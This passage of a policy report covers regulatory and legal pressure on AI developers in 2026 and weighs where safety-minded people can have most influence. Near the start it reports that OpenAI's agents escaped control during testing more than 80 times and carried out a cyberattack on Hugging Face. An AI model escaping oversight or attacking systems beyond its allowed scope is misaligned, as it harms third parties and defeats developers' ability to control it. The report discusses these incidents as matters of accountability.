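The companies have a serious legal defence, because the AI Act exempts some research before a product reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but argues that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, a developer could run a dangerous test without breaching the Act as long as the model stayed contained. The Commission may have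 a broader argument, because the Act separately requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of developing the most capable models.

The inquiries have not yet led to any traceable change in either company's internal governance. The questions may still help insiders, because someone at each company had to write down what had changed in its risk assessments. An employee who had unsuccessfully asked for a change could point out that it was missing from the company's answer.

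### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026, in the first state lawsuit over the agents' cyberattacks. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its internal policies and created a public nuisance.

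According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents, but International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were losses of control OpenAI had reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the allegations.

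OpenAI told the Associated Press that the state was singling it out for a problem every major developer had found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It also said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misbehaviour. Other developers' incidents support the first claim, but they do not show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or its public statements accurate.

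The state seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if it counted each misled customer as a violation. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more to its governance, and a judge could punish the company for disobeying it.

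The case also tests the 2025 settlement, in which California secured regular meetings and a promise of timely information. Bonta's office nevertheless needed subpoenas, and still complains that it received mostly public material, blog posts and redacted messages. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the office does not know the full scale of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. The settlement gave the state its strongest control over changes to the company's structure, but the July attack came from day-to-day research.

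OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators on the day Bonta sued, but the lawsuit is very unlikely to have led to the agreements because Transluce's announcement is dated three days earlier, though the state's investigation was already under way by then. OpenAI cited the White House Accord as a reason for the programme, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### How outside pressure helps or weakens insiders

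Outside pressure helps insiders most when it gives them a date or a legal duty. Before a quarterly meeting with the attorney general's office, an OpenAI adviser can ask what the company will say about an unresolved problem. Having to explain the problem on a set date makes it harder to postpone fixing it. The California complaint gives compliance staff a similar argument, because it cites the company's failure to follow its own policies as evidence against the company. The foundation's directors have a personal reason to ask harder questions now that the state has also sued the foundation.

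However, a company may respond by promising less. If a detailed internal policy can become evidence in court, a cautious lawyer may recommend a vaguer one. Policy staff can counter that vague rules also make it harder for the company to prove it took reasonable care.

Lawsuits can also make a company more secretive. Staff may stop writing down concerns, and managers may route safety discussions through lawyers to try to keep them out of court. Anthropic's evaluators cannot see legally privileged material, so this practice could hide safety discussions from evaluators too. A sensible rule would keep incident records and technical findings in the ordinary safety files and reserve privilege for real legal advice.

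Trust between colleagues may also suffer. Bonta's office has publicly asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. That gives witnesses a place to report what they know, but it could also lead managers to restrict access to documents or suspect staff who raise objections. OpenAI's subpoenas had a related effect, because an adviser who regularly spoke to Encode was then in contact with a group the company treated as an opponent in court. Advisers who need outside contacts should agree with their manager in advance on what they may discuss.

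### Comparing the outside actors

| Actor | Access | Independence | Legal force | Speed | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general, 2025 settlement | Company documents and regular meetings | High | Binding agreement | Over a year | High; both sides must agree to end it |
| European Commission | Written replies; can also evaluate models | High, but under pressure from Washington | Fines and limits on sale | At least five months from disclosure to proceedings | Untested |
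| Court in the California case | Evidence the parties obtain and present | High | Binding orders | Probably years | High, if the state wins and keeps its order on appeal |
| Journalists | Leaks and interviews | High, but reliant on sources | None | Days | High once the company changes contracts |
| Advocates and scorecards | Public documents and former staff | Depends on funders | None; can persuade officials | Weeks to years | Low without a law or agreement |
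| Embedded evaluators | Deepest technical access | Mixed; the developer chooses them | Only what their contracts provide | One to two months after the pledges | Low; OpenAI's first two pilots last weeks or months |

Journalists brought about change fastest when the remedy was simple and fully under the company's control. Vox could show that an exit agreement was unfair without understanding a model, and OpenAI could correct it with a letter. A week of bad publicity is unlikely to change how a company tests its agents, because that takes expertise, money and continuing checks.

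Officials who can compel a company to change often lack technical access to its systems, and the evaluators who have that access lack the power to compel. California's settlement partly solves this by letting the attorney general hire experts at the foundation's expense. This right currently covers only transactions that require 21 days' notice. If the state extended it to serious safety incidents, OpenAI would still pay the experts, but they would answer to a public official instead of the company.

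## Judging influence and choosing where to work

A person choosing between working for a developer, a regulator or an outside evaluator needs some idea of how much difference they would make in each place. The relevant measure is counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that person or team. It is hard to estimate even in hindsight. *AI policy and strategy research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, warns that after a government enacts a policy, it is usually hard to know whether a particular piece of research made a difference, or even whether the policy was good overall.

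### Four checks on a claim of influence

Suppose a policy team says it persuaded its company to delay a launch. Four checks help to decide how much credit the team deserves:

1. Date the advice. Find the document that recommended the change, and compare its date and wording with the decision.
2. Look for rival causes, such as a new law, a large customer, a competitor's move or bad press.
3. Ask what a likely replacement would have done in the same job.
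4. See whether the change survived a reorganisation.

A team cannot have caused a change that the company began before the team recommended it, but advice that came earlier may still have had no effect. A close match between the wording of the advice and that of the change is stronger evidence than timing. A long delay does not rule out influence. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, began studying AI export controls in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI, and its researchers later testified to Congress on the subject. But the longer the delay, the more other possible causes there are.

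Several of these causes can arise within a short time. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called publicly for slower AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that some AI workers were urging top executives to pause until proper safeguards existed. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had started a worldwide debate that same week. Planned share listings, Chinese competition and fear of antitrust cases discouraged a slowdown. When several companies change position together, a shared cause is more likely than one team's memo, although the others may simply have followed Amodei. An adviser who had argued for a slower pace in August would need more specific evidence of their influence, such as a commitment that closely matched their draft.

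The replacement is harder to observe because that person never took the job. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that if a safety-minded engineer turns down work on making models behave as intended, the company will hire someone equally skilled who does not care about existential risk. In that case, the two would differ only in their priorities. They probably differ in skill as well, since companies usually offer a job to the candidate they think is best. Useful evidence about what a replacement would do includes what the previous employee did in the post and what people in the same job at rival companies recommend. Sometimes the company would leave the post empty.

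A reorganisation can show whether a practice continues without the people who argued for it. OpenAI, for example, kept publishing system cards after Miles Brundage's team was gone, though California's reporting law may now be part of the reason. The team can still take credit for starting the practice.

#### Anthropic's draft federal bill

The checks also apply to influence towards less caution. In late 2026 Anthropic faced heavy criticism over a draft federal AI bill that it had been circulating privately. According to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the bill would have let the federal government halt a training run only if the Commerce Secretary proved to a single court in Washington that there was an imminent risk. Each order would have expired after 45 days. The draft would also have barred states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident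 reports. Anthropic's head of federal affairs defended the draft at length, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state laws.

The timing suggests that public criticism led to the promised rewrite, though employees may have objected too. Asking what a replacement would have done is more useful for judging the original draft. Anthropic had been in conflict with the Trump administration for much of the year, so almost any policy team there would have wanted to limit federal officials' discretion. Wiblin accepts that motive, but points out that it is a reason for leaving more power with the states. The limits on state laws are therefore better evidence of the judgement of whoever wrote and approved the draft than the limits on federal discretion are. It is too early to know how much the criticism achieved, because Anthropic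 had not offered to let states halt training or deployment when Wiblin wrote.

### Why insiders overrate their influence and outsiders miss it

Advisers may overestimate their own influence because they see their memo and the decision that followed it, but may not see the customer's complaint or the lawyer's warning that reached the same executive that week. They also tend to remember the advice that worked, and they have a personal reason to believe that the job matters. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, describes a similar bias in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), where he says he believed what he needed to believe so that he could keep doing work he loved. He was writing about his view of AI's risks, but the same pressure could affect an adviser's view of their own usefulness.

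Outsiders usually underestimate an adviser's influence, because much of it leaves no public trace. If a policy team stops a bad product at the design stage, nobody outside learns about it, and confidentiality agreements prevent the team from telling them. Hidden influence isn't necessarily good, though. Outsiders can just as easily miss a threshold that staff loosened before the company published it.

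Outsiders can also overrate their own campaigns. Wiblin thinks public and internal pressure on AI companies has achieved a remarkable amount given how little effort has gone into it. He may be right, but he is also trying to recruit more people to apply that pressure.

A private forecast makes it harder for advisers to overestimate their own influence. Before a decision, the adviser writes down how likely the company is to adopt a safeguard without their advice. If they write 70% and the company adopts it, they can claim to have raised the chance of adoption by at most 30 percentage points. Because the adviser will be tempted to guess low, a colleague in another department can make the same forecast independently as a check.

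### A simple estimate for comparing jobs

The same reasoning can be applied to a job that someone has not yet taken. For one type of decision, a rough estimate is:

influence = chance the decision arises × change in the chance of a good outcome × share of the effect that lasts × number of companies affected

The second factor compares the applicant with the person who would otherwise get the job. The result is the expected number of companies where the decision turns out better and stays better. The numbers below are illustrative.

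| Factor | In-house adviser | Regulator's official |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the decision arises | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Change in the chance of a good outcome, compared with the replacement | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Number of companies affected | 1 | 5 |
| Result | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The in-house adviser will probably face the decision, because the company must decide on releases whether or not any law requires a review. But the adviser has only a small effect on one company, and half of that effect disappears when the team or its executive changes. The official may never get to write the rule, but if written, the rule would cover five companies and be hard to repeal. On these numbers, the official has four and a half times as much influence.

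That ranking depends heavily on the chance that the government makes the rule. If the chance falls from 0.2 to 0.04, the official's result is 0.04 × 0.10 × 0.9 × 5 = 0.018, slightly below the adviser's 0.02. The two jobs are equal when the chance is about 0.044. Few people could confidently tell a 4% chance from a 10% chance, so a small difference between the results is a weak reason to choose either job.

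The in-house result can change just as much. If all four rivals fully copied the adviser's practice, it would affect five companies and the result would rise to 0.10, just above the official's original score. Companies do copy each other's safety frameworks, although often in a weaker form. But if the adviser's likely replacement would give almost the same advice, the second factor could fall to 0.01 and the result to 0.004.

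Applicants can improve the estimate by checking what a particular agency can do. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* recommends comparing institutions by their formal powers, such as the authority to regulate companies or fund research, and by their informal ones. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* notes that chances to change policy can come and go quickly, and that officials already in place can act on them. It also warns that many of these posts depend on which party holds power, so an applicant could wait years.

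#### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only one of the many kinds of decision a job involves. An in-house adviser who faced five similar decisions would have a total effect of 0.10 if the effects were independent. The formula also gives every company equal weight, although a better decision at the company with the most capable model may matter far more than one at a small rival.

**Harm.** The second factor can be negative. An adviser who makes a good outcome 5 percentage points less likely scores −0.02, and a confident person with poor judgement could do this without noticing. Officials can also do harm, and a mistake in a rule would affect every company it covers. The 80,000 Hours guide to government work rates the risk of accidental harm as higher there than in most other governance careers.

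An adviser may make one decision safer but also help the company win customers, recruits or political support that let it build more capable models sooner. A respected safety advocate can do this just by joining, because officials may trust the company more as a result. Whether this does harm depends on whether the company is more careful than the rivals it would overtake.

**Skills and contacts.** Someone early in their career may learn enough at a developer to become a much better regulator later. This benefit can outweigh a low score in the first job, but only if the person eventually moves. High pay and unvested shares make leaving harder.

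### Arguments for and against working inside

People who broadly agree on AI's risks disagree about where to work, often because they make different assumptions about what staff can change.

#### Dean Ball's case for going inside

Ball explained his move to OpenAI in June and July 2026, before he had seen the company from within. His argument has four premises:

1. The most important decisions will concern internal deployment and AI systems that help to improve AI.
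2. Companies will make these decisions before release, while regulation normally starts at release.
3. Governments lack the expertise to catch up.
4. Good advice on these decisions requires detailed knowledge that outsiders don't have.

In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ball said that he hadn't been able to get beyond abstract ideas about how developers should govern themselves at either the White House or a think tank. He said his writing might reach a few influential people, but he wanted to help shape the decisions directly.

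The second premise is weakened by the fact that some of California's and the EU's rules apply before release. METR's access at Anthropic weakens the fourth premise, because METR's researchers can learn a great deal without working for the company.

The argument also depends on a fifth premise, that the company will act on good advice. Ball expected to sit on an internal mission advisory body of researchers, global affairs staff and others that decides some questions of policy and internal governance. That could give him a say in those decisions, but he did not explain who could overrule the body. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that he needed to work inside a company because of his particular career, and that others could do good AI policy work from outside.

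#### Miles Brundage's case for leaving

Brundage reached the opposite conclusion after six years at OpenAI. He thought neither the company nor the world was ready for much more capable AI. He had already given OpenAI's leaders much of his advice and believed he could do more to prepare the world through public research and advocacy elsewhere. He also expected policymakers to take his warnings more seriously once he left, since they often dismiss industry claims about rapid progress as hype. He accepted that he would lose access to some information, but believed enough was public to justify urgent action.

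The best reply is that advice goes out of date. Executives who heard Brundage's recommendations in 2024 have since had to make decisions about internal agents, cyberattacks and models that speed up research. They needed advice on those decisions too, but his team no longer existed.

Although Brundage left OpenAI, he thought that in many or most cases people should work there if they could, and that some staff needed to argue for good policy positions within the company. But he thought policy research was more likely than safety or security work to benefit from being done outside it, which makes sense because the value of policy research depends more on whether readers believe the researcher is independent.

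#### Yoshua Bengio's call to leave

In October 2026 Bengio asked safety-minded researchers to leave the leading companies altogether. His premises are broader than Brundage's:

1. No company or country is ready to build much more capable AI safely.
2. Safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough, and it can conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.
3. Shareholders, profit and competition constrain chief executives, and governments are not on track to regulate in time.
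4. Safer projects outside these companies need more people.

Bengio acknowledges that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in where people choose to work, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that needs staff and is trying to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, so he can point to a real alternative.

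The blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known reply in an essay against what he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander supports a global pause but doubts it will happen. If it doesn't, he wants careful companies to have a lead over their rivals and staff who will use that lead to make AI safe. If everyone who shares Bengio's concerns has left by then, the people deciding how to use the lead will be the ones who worry least. Zvi Mowshowitz summarises and disputes the essay in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

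Mowshowitz answers that this may be true of a mass departure but does not settle what one person should do, because a single resignation leaves most safety staff in place and can warn the public. He also rejects the idea that it is acceptable to build a dangerous system because someone else would otherwise do so. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that Alexander's fallback plan amounts in practice to a plain race for dominance, since in both, people who consider themselves the good side build dangerous AI as fast as they can.

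The main question is how likely a careful company is to succeed with a short lead. Alexander thought a really good version of his fallback plan had at least a 90% chance of working. One of his critics thought it was wild to expect a company to solve the problem alone with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Someone has a strong reason to stay if they share Alexander's estimate, and to leave if they think the chance is 10%.

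Bengio's second premise is weaker for an adviser who works on stricter rules for internal deployment than for the researchers he addressed. A method that makes models more obedient can also make them easier to sell, whereas a stricter deployment rule will usually slow the company down. The premise applies better to an adviser whose main job is to persuade officials that existing safeguards are enough.

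Joe Benton took a middle course in August 2026, leaving Anthropic's safety team to join METR, believing that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he doubts that political support for restraint will grow while the public can't see what is happening inside the companies. An evaluator could provide some of that visibility if its agreement with the company lets it publish its findings.

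#### 80,000 Hours' conditional advice

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* describes some jobs at these companies as among the best ways to reduce AI risk, and others as so harmful that people should probably avoid them. It lists training, pay and prestige as benefits, and the danger of speeding up the development of harmful systems as a drawback.

This advice fits the evidence better than a general rule, since a lobbyist and the drafter of a safety framework can have opposite effects at the same company. Its weakness is that it relies on a person's judgement, which the job may change. According to the guide itself, money and colleagues can make it harder to think objectively about risks.

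Employees can partly protect themselves by deciding in advance what would make them leave. Halberstadt recommends stating such red lines publicly before joining. Ball had one for government work, and told The Cognitive Revolution that he would have resigned from the Trump administration when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A useful red line is an event that others could recognise, such as the company releasing a model over a safety committee's objection. "If the company stops taking safety seriously" is too vague, because an employee can always find a reason to put off leaving.

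#### The claim that internal policies get too much attention

Some sceptics think that advocates should largely stop worrying about safety frameworks and board structures. They argue that training leading models requires huge investments, which only profit-seeking investors and suppliers can provide. Companies will therefore abandon any internal rule that becomes expensive, and will pay policy staff only while their work serves the business. On this view, talented people should work for governments or independent groups, and officials should treat a developer's policy team like any other lobby.

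Altman's return to OpenAI and Anthropic's removal of its general commitment to pause both support part of this argument. But companies sometimes risk large losses, as Anthropic did when it refused the defence department's terms.

A stronger reply is that companies' internal policies often shape the law. California, New York and the EU have all built laws on companies' safety frameworks, so advocates who ignored those frameworks would have missed an early chance to influence the laws. The sceptics' advice to officials is still sensible. A legislator can take good ideas from a developer's policy team and check separately who benefits from them.

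### Whether researchers have more power than policy staff

Technical researchers are probably harder to replace than policy experts. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, reports one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. It adds that the number had grown and that standout researchers received $5 million or more a year. Hall and Sun's headcount suggests that there are far more policy experts, although probably few of them understand advanced AI.

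Researchers have bargaining power because they are scarce. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* that if a dozen top researchers threatened to leave, their company would want to negotiate whether or not the law required it. US law protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions, even without a formal union. Alexander suggests organizing first over the automation of AI research, because it threatens researchers' jobs as well as public safety. Employees who strike over a safety issue unrelated to their working conditions lose that protection and have to rely on being hard to replace.

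Astral Codex Ten also suggests that staff at two companies could both refuse to build the same dangerous design, so that neither company would fear losing ground to the other. This could help when executives worry that an agreement between the companies would break competition law. The blog acknowledges that its example may be borderline legal, so employees would need their own lawyer before trying it.

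Employees hold this power mainly as a group. Brookings doubts that any single employee can stop a release, because executives control the budgets and can find other people to do the work. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 also suggests that specialist skills do not protect individuals. Researchers do not always use their power to push for caution. They made their largest show of it so far in 2023, when a staff letter helped restore Altman as OpenAI's chief executive.

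Researchers can refuse to build something, but they may not know what rule to ask for or which executive can approve it. A policy adviser who has already drafted the rule can turn a vague complaint into a specific demand. At OpenAI, staff complained about lobbying shortly before the company switched to a stronger Illinois bill, which legislators had already written. Policy advisers who want more influence would therefore benefit from getting to know the researchers whose departure would hurt the company most.

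Researchers' advantage may not last. Alexander thinks AI could start to make researchers obsolete as early as 2027. If he is right, agreements they win now, such as a staff representative on the board or guaranteed access for evaluators, would matter more than a promise to consult them later. Automation could weaken policy staff's position too, since AI can draft briefings and analyse bills, but someone will still have to answer to regulators and courts.

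### Questions to ask before accepting a post

Applicants have the most bargaining power between receiving an offer and accepting it. The decision map described earlier shows who can approve or stop a decision, and the answers to these questions show where the new job would fit on it.

| Question | Encouraging answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| To whom will I report, and who sets my pay? | An executive who does not run the launches or lobbying I will assess | The manager whose work I am supposed to question |
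| How can I reach the board? | A named committee and a written route for dissent | "You can always talk to the chief executive" |
| What can I publish without approval? | A short list of exceptions, a review deadline and an appeal | The communications team decides case by case |
| When did the company last follow advice that cost it something? | A dated example of a delay, a lost sale or a changed position on a bill | Only examples that also helped the business |
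| What happened to my predecessor's work? | Someone still maintains it | Nobody knows |
| What may I say after I leave? | Anything except specific confidential information | A promise not to criticise the company |

The question about costly advice is the most revealing, but an honest manager may be unable to describe a confidential decision in detail. They should still be able to give the year, the kind of decision and what changed. The applicant can then ask a former team member what happened and which advice the company rejected. If the company agrees to a right to publish or access to the board, the applicant should get it in the contract, because the manager who promised it may be gone after the next reorganisation.
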